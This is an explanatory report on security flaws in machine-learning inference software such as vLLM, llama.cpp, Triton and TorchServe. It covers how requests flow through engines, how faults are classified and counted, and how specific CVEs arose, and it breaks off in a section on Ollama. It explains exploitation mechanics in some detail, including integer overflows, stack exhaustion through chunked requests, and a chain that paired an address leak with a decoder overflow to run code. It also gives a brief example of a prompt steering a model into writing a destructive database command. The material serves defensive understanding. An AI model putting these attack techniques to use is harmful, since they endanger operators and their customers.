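# Software vulnerabilities and logic bugs in machine-learning inference services, and how they arise

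## What software stands between a request and a model's answer?

Inference means using a trained machine-learning model to compute an output from a new input, such as a label for a photograph or a reply to a question. An inference service is a running system that accepts requests, usually over a network, and returns the model's outputs. Within the service, the inference engine is the program that loads the model and computes the outputs. Two open-source engines that come up often in the security literature are vLLM, built for data centres, and llama.cpp, which also runs on laptops and phones.

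A model is a set of numbers, called weights. Everything around the weights is ordinary software. It reads files, checks keys, allocates memory and exchanges messages with other machines, and it can fail in all the ways a web shop's software can. Someone who finds such a fault may be able to crash the service, read another customer's conversation or take over the machine, even if the model works as trained.

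*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical parts of an engine for large language models (LLMs). An initializer reads the operator's settings and opens a network port, and a model loader puts the weights on the hardware. For each request, a request parser reads the prompt and its settings, a job manager tracks the jobs under way, an input processor turns text into numbers, and an output processor turns numbers back into text. A resource manager allocates memory, a backend adapter deals with the hardware, and a communicator passes messages between servers.

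Engines divide these jobs among processes differently. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes an API server process that receives requests and prepares inputs, an engine core process that decides what runs next, and one worker process that controls each graphics processor (GPU). A machine with four GPUs therefore typically runs six processes. A machine with eight GPUs split into four groups of two runs seventeen.

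### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer of a hosted service uploads a photograph of a receipt and asks for the total. Every step that follows depends on an earlier step, or a person, having got something right. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, a vocabulary for describing software faults, calls this kind of dependence a "reliance", meaning a security-relevant assumption that leads to trouble if nobody can guarantee it.

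**Gateway and key check.** The request first reaches a gateway, a server that holds the keys and forwards each request to a model. The gateway looks up the customer's API key (a secret string sent with every request), checks whether that customer may use the model, and may limit how often the customer can call it. The engine behind the gateway may also check a key, but vLLM has none set by default, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. Intel's model server likewise requires no authorization unless a key is configured, according to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*. Operators who keep these defaults rely on the gateway being the only way in. Even when a key is set, vLLM checks it only for web addresses that begin with certain prefixes. vLLM's *Security* guide documents this limit and recommends putting a proxy in front of the engine to forward requests for a short list of addresses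 and block the rest.

**Request parser.** The parser reads the question, the image and a set of options, all supplied by a stranger. One option, *n*, sets how many separate answers the engine generates. Memory and computing time grow in proportion to *n*, so a single request with a huge *n* can exhaust the machine's resources. vLLM rejects values above 16,384 by default, and its developers suggest a lower limit, such as 64 or 128, for a public service.

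**Image decoder.** The photograph arrives either as bytes inside the request or as a web address. If it is an address, the service fetches the picture, so the customer chooses where a machine inside the operator's network connects. OpenVINO refuses all such addresses unless the operator allows particular domains, while vLLM restricts domains only if the operator turns the restriction on. The decoder then unpacks the compressed file into a grid of pixels. The grid size declared in the file's header may be false, or it may be accurate but enormous. By default, vLLM refuses remote files over 256 megabytes and images over about 179 million pixels, and it applies the pixel limit before reserving memory for the image. Decoders are often third-party libraries, and llama.cpp's *Security Policy* warns that their security varies.

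**Resizing.** A vision model expects pictures of particular dimensions, so the service shrinks or stretches the photograph and then rescales the colours. vLLM's *Multi-Modal Data Processing* gives the usual arithmetic. For a pixel value *x* between 0 and 255 in colour channel *c*,

*y* = (*x*/255 − *m*<sub>c</sub>) / *s*<sub>c</sub>

where *m*<sub>c</sub> and *s*<sub>c</sub> are a fixed mean and standard deviation for that channel. If both are 0.5, black becomes −1 and full brightness becomes 1. The result is useful only if the constants match the ones from training, and if the shrunken picture still shows what a person saw in the original.

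**Chat template and tokenizer.** A language model takes one long sequence as input. The chat template, a short script that often comes with the model's files, builds the text of that sequence by joining the operator's instructions, the earlier turns and the new question, with markers to show who wrote what. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. A run of placeholder tokens marks the picture's place in the request. *The multimodal pipeline*, the documentation of another engine, describes how a vision encoder turns the pixels into a series of vectors, a further layer converts these to the language model's dimensions, and the engine inserts them where the placeholders are. The number of placeholders must equal the number of vectors. The operator also relies on the template's author, and on customers being unable to type a marker that passes for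 the operator's.

**Scheduler and batch.** A GPU works efficiently only on many requests at once, so the engine batches them, computing several together. *BlockJack* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the scheduler takes requests in order of arrival and batches continuously, so that new requests can join and finished ones can leave between computing steps. Our customer's receipt may share a step with a dozen strangers' questions, and only correct bookkeeping keeps their data separate. In larger services, scheduling spans many machines. *RTP-LLM* (2026) reports that at Alibaba, a front end sends just the prompt's length and some cache keys to a master, which picks workers by their load and by what they have already cached. The front end then sends the tokens directly to those workers.

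**KV cache.** The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass (the prefill phase), then generates its answer one token at a time (the decoding phase). *FailSafe* (2025) explains that the KV cache links these phases by storing intermediate results for every token, so each decoding step computes only the newest token. Engines also reuse these results between requests that begin with the same text. By default, vLLM shares them across all requests, which is harmless when a server has one customer but riskier when it has many. Reuse also needs a reliable way to tell that two inputs are the same. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which routes requests among engines, identifies an image by its full web address by default, which works only if the address always returns the same image.

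**Workers.** The worker processes hold the weights and do the arithmetic. When a model spans several machines, they exchange data over the network. vLLM's traffic between machines is insecure by default. The PyTorch component that carries part of it sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks, which PyTorch's developers chose for speed. The traffic is therefore safe only if nobody else can reach the ports it uses.

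**Output processor and filter.** The output processor converts the generated tokens into text, formats it as the customer requested, and sends it. Many operators add a filter that scans the answer for forbidden content, but it helps only if it scans the same text the recipient will read.

### Vulnerabilities and how people record them

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. In other words, they can read or alter data they should not, or stop the product from working. Many broken assumptions only annoy people and are not vulnerabilities. An *exploit* is the input or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The most serious result is usually *remote code execution*, in which an attacker runs their own instructions on a server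 over a network.

Once a vulnerability is public, it normally gets a CVE number, which identifies that one flaw. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of fault. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* gives the example of CWE-787, "Out-of-bounds Write". Thousands of unrelated programs can have such a fault, and each case would get its own CVE number.

The organisations that assign CVE numbers are often the software's own suppliers. The CVE Program forbids them to base assignment decisions solely on the type of technology, including artificial intelligence. It tells them that insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but that a way to bypass a detection filter should not, unless the product claims to detect that specific pattern. Suppliers still have some discretion, so a project's CVE count depends partly on what its maintainers accept as a vulnerability.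 The maintainers of llama.cpp, for example, treat a bug that only lets a caller make the server unavailable as an ordinary issue, although the CVE definition includes loss of availability.

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026), a record in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp. Before version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw, a template inside a model file could run code on the computer that loaded the file. The flaw scores 9.6 because the attack comes over a network, is not complicated, needs no account and requires a user to load the file; the damage can spread beyond the faulty component; and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high.

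None of that measures how many people run the faulty version or whether anyone is attacking it. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". In April 2026, faced with record numbers of CVEs, NIST gave up its aim of analysing every one. It no longer routinely adds its own score when the body that assigned the CVE has supplied one (The Hacker News, 2026), so fewer CVEs now get a second score.

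### Four attackers

How bad a fault is depends a good deal on who can get at it.

An *anonymous caller* can reach the service but has no key. Behind a strict gateway, the caller controls perhaps only the connection and the first few lines of a request. On a vLLM server exposed directly to the internet, the caller can use every address that the key check does not cover, and vLLM's list of those addresses includes one that runs the model.

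A *tenant* is one of several customers or users who share the service. A tenant has a valid key and so chooses the prompts, images, web addresses, options and timing of its requests. Tenants also share batches and caches, which lets them observe one another in ways an outsider cannot.

The *supplier of model files* can attack without sending a request. This attacker controls the weights, the tokenizer's data, the chat template and the header fields that the loader reads, and the operator installs them all voluntarily. The same is true of adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialize a shared model for one customer. llama.cpp's maintainers tell users to run untrusted models only in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the rest of the machine.

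*Someone who can reach the internal network* might be an employee, or an intruder who has broken into an unrelated server on it. That person can connect to ports that the designers meant only for the engine's own processes. vLLM has an optional second interface, gRPC, with no authentication, so anyone who can reach it can run or pause the model.

A malicious tenant can also gain some of an insider's network access through server-side request forgery. The tenant submits an internal address as an image URL, which gets the server to make a connection that the tenant could not make directly.

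### Software fault or model weakness?

People use "AI vulnerability" for very different things. One way to sort them is to imagine that the operator replaces the weights with those of a model that is much harder to fool, and changes nothing else. If the fault would still be there, it is a fault in the software.

Replacing the model's weights does not fix a decoder that crashes on a malformed image, because the decoder runs before the model receives any input.

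An attacker can alter an image very slightly so that a classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The decoder and resizer still process the image correctly, and the model applies its weights as trained. A good enough model would get the sign right, so this is a weakness of the model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* agrees that the model should not get a CVE, since all models are open to this sort of attack and a CVE number would not point anyone to a fix. But it places the failure in the surrounding application, for not detecting or limiting hostile inputs. That seems hard to justify when the application cannot tell an altered image from an unaltered one.

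The harder case is a program that passes whatever the model writes to a database as a command. A customer could type a prompt that leads the model to write a command deleting the order history, and the database would run it. The model contributes to the problem, since a better one would write such commands less often, but the program would still run any command it received. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* describes a model as layers of mathematics that mix trustworthy and untrustworthy inputs, so the model's output should be trusted no more than its least trustworthy input. The dependable fix is to change the software so that it uses a database account without permission to delete orders.

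Two 2017 papers, *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues) and *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues), first distinguished bugs in the implementation from weaknesses of learning algorithms. According to minutes of the CVE Board, its working group on AI has taken a similar view, stressing that most issues arise in the applications of models and not in the models themselves.

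A model file can carry both kinds of problem. If an attacker has trained a hidden behaviour into the weights, replacing the weights removes it, and NVIDIA regards this as the only case in which a model might deserve its own CVE. Replacing the weights would not fix the template flaw in llama-cpp-python, because the hostile template would still be in the file. Replacing the whole file would remove that template, but an unpatched version of llama-cpp-python would still be vulnerable to the next malicious file the user loaded.

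## How are these faults classified, and which kinds are most common?

TorchServe is a server for models built with PyTorch. An operator adds a model by giving TorchServe an archive, a single file that contains the model's weights, code and settings, and TorchServe unpacks it into a directory. The name of each file in the archive can include a path. Before version 0.9.0, TorchServe did not check these paths. If a path led out of the intended directory, TorchServe would write the file there, anywhere on the disk that its own permissions allowed.

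CVE-2023-48299 is a simple flaw, but people could reasonably classify it in several ways, depending on their purpose.

### Four ways to sort a fault

Programmers usually sort faults by the mistake in the code, and CWE is the standard catalogue for this. Its entries form a tree, with a few broad types called pillars at the top and more specific types below. The TorchServe flaw is a *path traversal* (CWE-22), in which a program fails to keep a file path inside its intended directory. Path traversal comes under the pillar "Improper Control of a Resource Through its Lifetime" because a file is a resource. Sorting faults this way helps with repairs because the same mistake has much the same remedy in any program. For path traversal, the program works out where the path really leads and refuses it if it leads outside the directory.

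CWE types can be too narrow for counting, though. An aggregator's page, *vLLM — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, gives 20 different CWE types for 30 flaws in vLLM. Three of these (CWE-400, CWE-409 and CWE-770) cover flaws with much the same result, in which a caller makes the server use too much memory.

A second method is to sort faults by component. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of vulnerabilities in software for large language models, treats TorchServe as model-serving software. Within TorchServe, the fault is in the part that accepts and unpacks new models. Operators can immediately check whether they run that component and who can reach it. But projects divide their software into components differently, so the same job may be in the engine in one product and in the gateway in another.

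Testers often start from the symptom, because it is the first thing they see. With TorchServe there may be no visible symptom, because the model loads normally while an extra file appears somewhere on the disk. Liu and colleagues sorted engine bugs into six symptoms, including "silent error", in which something goes wrong internally and the engine does not detect it. Symptoms are a poor guide to how serious a fault is, since a crash is a nuisance if it needs a rare graphics card but a vulnerability if any stranger can cause it with one request.

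MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups them by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as getting in, running code, keeping access, stealing data or causing damage. The TorchServe flaw could come under several of these headings. An attacker could use it to run code by overwriting a program that the server later starts, or to tamper with the service's answers by replacing a model. ATLAS helps defenders think through what an intruder might do next, but it does not classify faults that nobody has attacked or identify what a programmer should change.

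### Six assumptions that fail

Sorting faults by what the programmer wrongly assumed helps explain why competent programmers keep making the same mistakes, which none of these methods explains very well. Six such assumptions cover most of the faults in inference services. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, a list of published flaws in vLLM, has at least one example of each.

| Assumption | How it fails | Example from vLLM |
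|---|---|---|
| Declared sizes are true | The program trusts a length, shape or count from outside, or sets no limit on it | A caller sent image data in the wrong shape and crashed the engine |
| Everyone sees the same input | A person or filter gets one version and the model gets another | vLLM combined audio channels differently from ordinary players, so the model could receive sounds that a listener would not notice |
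| Data cannot act | The program runs something that it should only have read | The engine used pickle to read messages from the network, so a message could run code |
| The caller is entitled | The service uses its own access on behalf of someone who has no right to it | Callers could get past the API key check |
| Requests do not affect one another | Data from one request reaches another | An arithmetic overflow could put one user's output into another user's response |
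| The code does what its author meant | The programmer made an ordinary mistake, and no hostile input is necessary | With one optional feature on, any request that used a repetition penalty crashed the server |

According to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, a team within the project coordinates the release of each fix with its advisory, so a flaw with a published advisory is usually fixed in a later version.

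A fault belongs under the assumption that would have prevented the harm if it had been true. TorchServe's code would have been safe if whoever chose the file paths had been entitled to write to those places, so its flaw belongs under "the caller is entitled". The person who chose the paths may not be the person who uploaded the archive. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could put harmful code into a publicly shared model, which an honest operator might then install. A password on the upload page would not prevent this.

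It seems better to keep the heading "data cannot act" for data that a program runs as code or as a command. That excludes the TorchServe flaw, even though the file path controlled where the server wrote. TorchServe wrote files, as it does with any archive, but put them in the wrong place. In server-side request forgery, the service likewise fetches a web address as usual, but the caller had no right to reach that address.

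The categories overlap. The overflow that mixed up two users' outputs began with a wrong number, but it is worrying because one customer could read another's answer. Crashes are also hard to classify, because nearly every crash of a shared engine interrupts other people's requests. If each of them counted as a failure of separation between requests, that category would absorb most of the others. It is more useful to classify a crash by its cause and keep the separation category for cases where data or timing passes from one request to another.

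### What 529 vulnerabilities had in common

Wang and colleagues made the broadest count of vulnerabilities in language-model software. They selected 567 popular GitHub projects and gathered 4,157 vulnerability records from public databases, security companies and huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. After they removed old, irrelevant and duplicate records, 597 remained. Two of the researchers independently labelled an initial sample and agreed only moderately well, with a kappa of 0.65 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). After clarifying their definitions, they reached 0.91 on the next sample. The final set contained 529 vulnerabilities that were relevant and had enough detail. They came from 75 projects and were reported between January 2023 and October 2024.

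| Root cause | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resource control | 242 | 45.7% |
| Neutralization | 133 | 25.1% |
| Access control | 65 | 12.3% |
| Calculation and exception handling | 14 | 2.6% |
| Other | 75 | 14.2% |

(The paper gives 75 for the last group in its text and 80 in its table, but only 75 brings the total to 529.)

Most cases in the "resource control" group, the largest in the study, involved programs that let outsiders choose file names or addresses. More than half of the group, 130 cases, were path traversals like TorchServe's. Another 45 let an outsider choose what the program connected to or trusted, including 25 server-side request forgeries, and 27 involved unsafe deserialization. Despite the group's name, only 18 cases involved running out of memory.

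*Neutralization* means processing text from outside so that another program will not interpret it as a command. Most of the 133 neutralization failures are of kinds familiar from web security. In 33 cases an attacker could insert a script into a web page that someone else would open, and in 26 an attacker could pass commands to the operating system.

CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", is the new category, with 28 cases. It covers programs that pass on a model's output without checking it. The imagined program that let a customer's prompt delete the order history would have this fault. Wang and colleagues cite a real case in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. One of its components ran database queries written by a model. The count depends somewhat on how the labellers chose between categories, since a program that runs Python code written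 by a model fits both CWE-1426 and the older entry for code injection.

Wang and colleagues observe that many projects are built on the assumption that the software will run in a private environment, but that many people run it on open networks without adequate access controls.

Grouping these cases by the assumption that failed gives a rather different picture. Path traversal, outsiders' choice of addresses and access-control failures all violate the assumption that "the caller is entitled", and together they make up about 240 cases, or 45%. Neutralization and deserialization faults violate the assumption that "data cannot act" and make up 160 cases, or 30%. False or unlimited sizes account for about 24 cases. The study's table has no separate category for two other assumptions, that everyone sees the same input and that requests do not affect one another.

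The study contains very little inference software, so this doesn't show that these two rarely fail. Of the 529 vulnerabilities, 21 were in model serving, 7 in model inference and 10 in gateways, for a total of 38, or 7%. Front ends, such as chat websites, had 210, and tools for logging and managing models had 124. Four projects supplied a third of the sample: AnythingLLM (a chat application), MLflow and Lunary (management tools), and PaddlePaddle (a training framework). The percentages mainly describe the software around inference engines, which routinely handles file uploads and displays web pages.

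### Bugs inside the engines

Liu and colleagues studied the engines themselves, but they counted all bugs, whether or not an attacker could exploit them. They chose five popular open-source engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. From each project's public issue tracker, they took a random sample of closed reports labelled as bugs, up to December 1, 2024. After they discarded reports that were actually questions or user errors, 929 bugs remained.

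| Symptom | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Crash | 65% |
| Unexpected output | 13% |
| A feature fails | 11% |
| Abnormal speed or resource use | 6% |
| Hang | 4% |
| Silent error | 1% |

Over 35% of the bugs did something other than crash the engine. The total includes bugs that occur while installing an engine or converting a model's file format, which nearly always cause a crash. Of the 664 bugs that appeared once the engine was loading models and answering requests, 363 caused crashes and 301 (about 45%) did not. The easiest automatic test, which sends an engine strange inputs and checks whether it crashes, would therefore miss a large share of the bugs that occur in service.

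The researchers traced the bugs to 28 root causes in five groups. Some bugs had more than one cause. Faulty functionality accounted for 41%, including 184 cases in which the programmer implemented an algorithm incorrectly. Environment problems, such as an unsupported graphics card or a changed version of another library, accounted for 29%, and configuration problems for 23%. Input and output processing and resource management accounted for only 4% each.

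This is compatible with the finding by Wang and colleagues that resource control was behind almost half of their vulnerabilities, because the two studies define resources differently. For Liu and colleagues a resource is memory, cache space or a GPU, while for Wang and colleagues it can be a file or a web address. The studies also started from different material, bugs in one and vulnerabilities in the other. Users will report a wrong calculation on one brand of graphics card, but an attacker usually has no use for it. Only 10 of the 929 bugs came from incorrect parsing of requests, but a larger share of parser bugs is likely to be dangerous because the parser is the first component a stranger can reach. Public trackers also miss some of the worst faults, because projects such as vLLM let people report vulnerabilities privately.

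The engines had similar kinds of bugs. The correlation between any two engines' mix of symptoms was above 0.9, and for root causes it was above 0.5. The location of bugs varied more. In TensorRT-LLM, 54% were in the tools that convert models. In vLLM, the most common locations were the model loader (21%) and the operators, the routines that do the arithmetic (17%). Most bugs in an engine therefore fall under "the code does what its author meant", a category that rarely appears in the vulnerability figures.

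### What the counts follow

An older study shows how much a count depends on who keeps records. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe, the frameworks and libraries people used to build AI systems before specialized language-model engines became common. Its data, which end in January 2023, include 3,049 vulnerabilities, 2,154 of them in TensorFlow. Nearly 9% did not fit any CWE type well. Insufficient control of resources caused 950 and faulty calculations caused 418, or 14%. In the later study by Wang and colleagues, calculation and exception handling together accounted for under 3%.

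Only 443 of the 3,049 flaws had official CVE records. The researchers found the rest by searching the projects' code changes for words such as "crash" and "overflow" and then reading the results. This method catches flaws that programmers fixed quietly, but it also uses "vulnerability" more broadly than usual. For example, it includes a Keras change that avoids dividing by zero while normalizing data, which fixes a real bug but one with no obvious benefit to an attacker.

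TensorFlow had 407 official records and PyTorch had one. This difference is not good evidence that PyTorch was much safer, since PyTorch was also a very large program, with about two million lines of code. Lai and colleagues note that TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that maintained its own list of security advisories.

The Wang sample has a similar bias. Of its 597 candidate records, 397, or two thirds, came from huntr, a site that pays for reports. Some of those flaws were also in the public databases, but the researchers appear to have kept huntr's copy when they removed duplicates. Bounty hunters have reason to prefer projects that the site covers and faults that they can find and demonstrate quickly, such as path traversal in a web application. They have much less reason to examine an engine that needs several expensive GPUs.

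The sample also ends just before attention shifted to inference engines. GitLab's list has one advisory for vLLM from 2024, 18 from 2025 and 37 from 2026, up to late October. The total of 56 for this one engine is twice the number Wang and colleagues found in all model-serving and inference software.

vLLM's developers added a lot of code for images, audio and video, which brought new faults, but far more people and programs were also looking for faults, so the rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that vLLM got much worse. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that CVEs of all kinds were more than 46% above the original forecast for the year, and attributes this to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. Reports of severe flaws rose even faster. According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, 21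 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The surge began in April, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview.

The number of vulnerabilities recorded for vLLM depends on the list. GitLab had 56, and a few days later a commercial tracker, vuln.today's *Vllm*, had 113. Ten of vuln.today's entries have the same publication time, to the minute, on October 25, so a rise in one week may only mean that someone cleared a backlog. Lists can also count a flaw twice. GitLab, for example, has two entries for a missing limit on the number of video frames in the same function.

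About half of GitLab's 56 entries describe ways to crash vLLM, stall it or exhaust its memory, which is a small category in the Wang sample. None of the 56 is mainly about path traversal, the most common fault in that sample. The entries also include clear violations of the two assumptions that had no category there. At least two flaws made the model's input differ from what a person would see or hear, and at least five let one request's data affect or leak into another's.

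The most common known vulnerability in an inference engine, as opposed to the websites around it, is probably one that lets a caller stop the service. This is partly because vLLM's maintainers publish advisories for such flaws, which llama.cpp's maintainers treat as ordinary bugs.

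## How can reading an input or a model file corrupt memory or stop the server?

Most file formats begin with a header that describes the data that follows. The header of a bitmap image gives its width, height and number of palette colours, and the header of a model file gives the shape of each array of weights. A program needs these numbers to reserve memory before it copies the data in. If it relies on the header alone, whoever wrote the file decides how much memory the program reserves, reads or overwrites.

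The reserved region is called a *buffer*. Engines do much of their heaviest work in C and C++, which are fast partly because they don't check whether a program stays inside its buffers. The memory just past the end of a buffer holds whatever the program stored there. An out-of-bounds write replaces that data, and an out-of-bounds read treats it as part of the input. If the program tries to access memory that doesn't belong to it, the operating system stops the process. The most dangerous writes replace a *pointer*, a stored memory address, because some pointers determine which code the program runs next.

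### When a number no longer fits

A program can check a size and still get it wrong, because computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. Suppose a file declares an array of 2<sup>32</sup> + 16 numbers, each four bytes long. The program reads this count correctly into a 64-bit variable, then passes it to an older function that reserves memory and accepts only 32 bits. The largest value that fits in 32 bits is 2<sup>32</sup> − 1, so the function receives only the remainder:

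(2<sup>32</sup> + 16) mod 2<sup>32</sup> = 16

It reserves 16 × 4 = 64 bytes. The loop that copies the data still uses the original count, so it tries to write 17,179,869,248 bytes into a 64-byte buffer. In practice the copying ends much sooner, because the file runs out or the process crashes.

Multiplication causes the same problem with numbers that look more ordinary. An image 65,537 pixels wide and 65,537 high has 4,295,098,369 pixels, but a 32-bit multiplication gives 131,073. A program that rejected any side longer than 100,000 pixels would accept this image and reserve far too little memory. Multiplying in 64 bits and comparing the product with a limit before reserving memory prevents this. Xiao and colleagues show a fix of this kind from OpenCV, a widely used library for images and video.

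llama.cpp's web server did not check whether a setting called *ndiscard* was negative. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026), a negative value could make the server write out of bounds in memory once the conversation had filled the model's context, the maximum length of text it can handle. The record lists versions up to commit 55d4206c8 as affected.

Rounding a number up can also make it overflow. A model file in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, specifies an alignment, and each block of data starts at a multiple of that number. Openwall's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in llama.cpp GGUF Format Parsers* (2026) claims that llama.cpp required the alignment to be a power of two but set no maximum, so rounding up to the next multiple could overflow. The "critical" rating is the reporter's own.

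### Old faults in image and sound libraries

In 2017, Xiao and colleagues looked for such faults in the machine-learning frameworks TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch. The models people built with these frameworks were small programs that relied on a large amount of underlying software.

| Framework | Lines of code | Other packages it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 1.2.1 | over 887,000 | 97 Python modules |
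| Torch7 | over 590,000 | 48 Lua modules |
| Caffe 1.0 | over 127,000 | 137 libraries |

The researchers found several dozen flaws, of which 15 had CVE numbers. All 15 were in the packages that the frameworks depended on, and 11 of them were in OpenCV. The researchers listed 12 as crashes or other ways to stop a program, two as heap overflows and one as an integer overflow. (The *heap* is the part of memory from which a program reserves buffers as it needs them.)

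A flaw in how OpenCV read bitmap files is a simple example of memory corruption. A bitmap file can include a palette, a numbered list of the colours in the picture. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for the palette, enough for 256 colours at four bytes each, but copied as many colours as the file's header declared. If the header declared more than 256, OpenCV wrote past the end of the reserved memory. Researchers used a malformed image to take control of a sample image classifier that came with Caffe and get a remote shell, a command line on the machine running the classifier.

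A program can also hang on bad input without accessing the wrong memory. TensorFlow applications often used numpy, a Python library for numerical work, whose *pad* function lengthens an array. If the array was empty, a variable became negative and a loop never met its condition for ending. The researchers made sound files that caused a sample application for recognizing street noises to hang indefinitely.

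Xiao and colleagues also warned of a third result, a changed classification. Another fault in OpenCV's bitmap reader let it write pixel data outside the image's buffer. If the classifier's answer was within reach, an attacker could overwrite "cat" with "dog" after the model had got it right, or make the program skip the model altogether. This differs from the altered stop sign, where the model itself makes the mistake. The researchers demonstrated the hang and the remote shell but described this attack only as a possibility. Later reports of memory faults in inference services have mostly concerned crashes, leaks and code execution, probably because someone who can write to a server's memory precisely enough to change one label can do something more profitable.

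The OpenCV developers confirmed the researchers' findings there, and the affected projects repaired many of the flaws.

### Sizes that a caller controls indirectly

A server can calculate the dangerous number itself rather than read it from the request. This happened in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which serves many kinds of models.

The HTTP standard lets a sender split a web request into chunks without announcing the total length, and sets no limit on the number of chunks. This is called *chunked transfer encoding*. Triton's networking library stored incoming data in segments. Before reading a request, Triton counted the segments and reserved 16 bytes on the *stack* to describe each one. The stack is a small region of memory that holds the working data of the functions a program is currently running, and on Linux it is often limited to 8 megabytes.

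Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* describes how a security engineer found this flaw in the first month of the job. A program that searches code for risky patterns flagged the stack reservation in several places. The engineer at first thought the danger was mostly theoretical, because an ordinary request has a single segment. But sending a request in thousands of tiny chunks could make the library split it into thousands of segments. Each chunk took 6 bytes to send and used 16 bytes of the server's stack, so a request of about 3 megabytes was enough to overrun the stack and crash Triton in its default configuration.

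The vulnerable code handled ordinary inference requests as well as administrative ones, and Triton's authentication was off by default. At least one of the flaws had been in the code for more than five years.

NVIDIA recorded the flaws as CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, and both scored 9.8. That seems high, because the engineer demonstrated only a crash. The engineer also wrote a program that tried many arrangements of chunks to find a way to run code, but gained only some influence over memory. A flaw that lets an unauthenticated attacker stop a service over a network, and do nothing more, normally scores 7.5. Trail of Bits argues that code execution was realistic, and cites a separate attack on Triton in which other researchers achieved it through shared memory. The higher score is defensible as a precaution, since one person's failure over a few weeks is weak evidence that code execution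 is impossible.

Version 25.07, released on August 4, 2025, fixed both flaws. Triton now reserves the space on the heap and returns an error if there isn't enough memory. The old stack reservation had no way to report failure. NVIDIA also added tests to catch the pattern if someone reintroduces it.

### Two faults that combine

An attacker who can overwrite a pointer still needs to know which address to write there. Operating systems make this hard with *address space layout randomization* (ASLR), which places a program's code and data at randomly chosen addresses each time the program starts. A wrong guess usually crashes the process, and the addresses change when it restarts.

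vLLM's CVE-2026-22778 got around this defence with an error message. When a caller sent an invalid image, the image library complained that it could not identify the file. Python's description of the object holding the image included its memory address, and vLLM sent the whole message back to the caller. The leaked address was on the heap, but it lay at a roughly known distance from the system's main code library. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, this cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. If a server needed one minute to restart after each wrong guess, 4 billion attempts would take more than 7,000 years and 8 attempts would take eight minutes.

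The other half of the attack targeted a third-party video decoder. vLLM passed videos to OpenCV, which came with its own copy of FFmpeg, a collection of decoders. FFmpeg's JPEG2000 decoder could handle frames that store brightness and colour in separate planes. Because the eye is less sensitive to detail in colour, each colour plane has half the width and height of the brightness plane and needs only a quarter of the memory.

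A field in the file specifies which plane is which. The decoder followed this field even if it exchanged brightness with colour, and so wrote a full-sized plane into a quarter-sized buffer. For a frame of width *W* and height *H*, at one byte per value, the excess is

*W* × *H* − (*W*/2) × (*H*/2) = 0.75 × *W* × *H*

Corgea's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing*, which reprints the vLLM maintainers' advisory, gives the example of a frame 150 pixels wide and 64 high. Writing the frame's 9,600-byte brightness plane into the 2,400-byte colour buffer overwrites the next 7,200 bytes of memory. Those bytes can include a pointer to code that the program will run later. With the leaked address, an attacker could work out what to replace the pointer with and run commands on the server.

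The leaked memory address alone exposed no customer's data, and without it the overflow would most likely have caused only a crash. Together, the two flaws received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker needed no API key, because a request could reach the decoder through a URL where vLLM did not check for one. Only servers running a model that accepts video were vulnerable to the full attack.

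According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, the attack depends on a flaw in the decoder, which is tracked separately as CVE-2025-9951. The decoder is in a video library inside OpenCV, so an operator who tracked only vLLM's advisories would have had little reason to look for a fault there. Red Hat rated the combination critical and found no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability, so the remaining option was to update. vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 are vulnerable.

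NVD lists this flaw only under CWE-532, a type for sensitive information in log files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) also lists CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow. Someone counting memory faults by CWE type in NVD's data would therefore miss one of the most serious cases in vLLM.

llama.cpp has also leaked addresses. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes an out-of-bounds read in the code that restores a saved session, which could put pointer values into the server's logs. An attacker needed permission to write to the directory of saved sessions, and the flaw scored only 6.3. Build b8487 fixed it.

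### Reading too much

Most of the faults so far either crash a program or take it over. Ollama's CVE-2026-7482 could do its damage without any visible failure.

Ollama lets people run language models on their own machines. It can create a new model from an uploaded GGUF file, often *quantizing* the weights (storing each number in fewer bits to save memory). The file's header lists the shape and position of each tensor (array of weights), and Ollama used these figures to decide how much to read.

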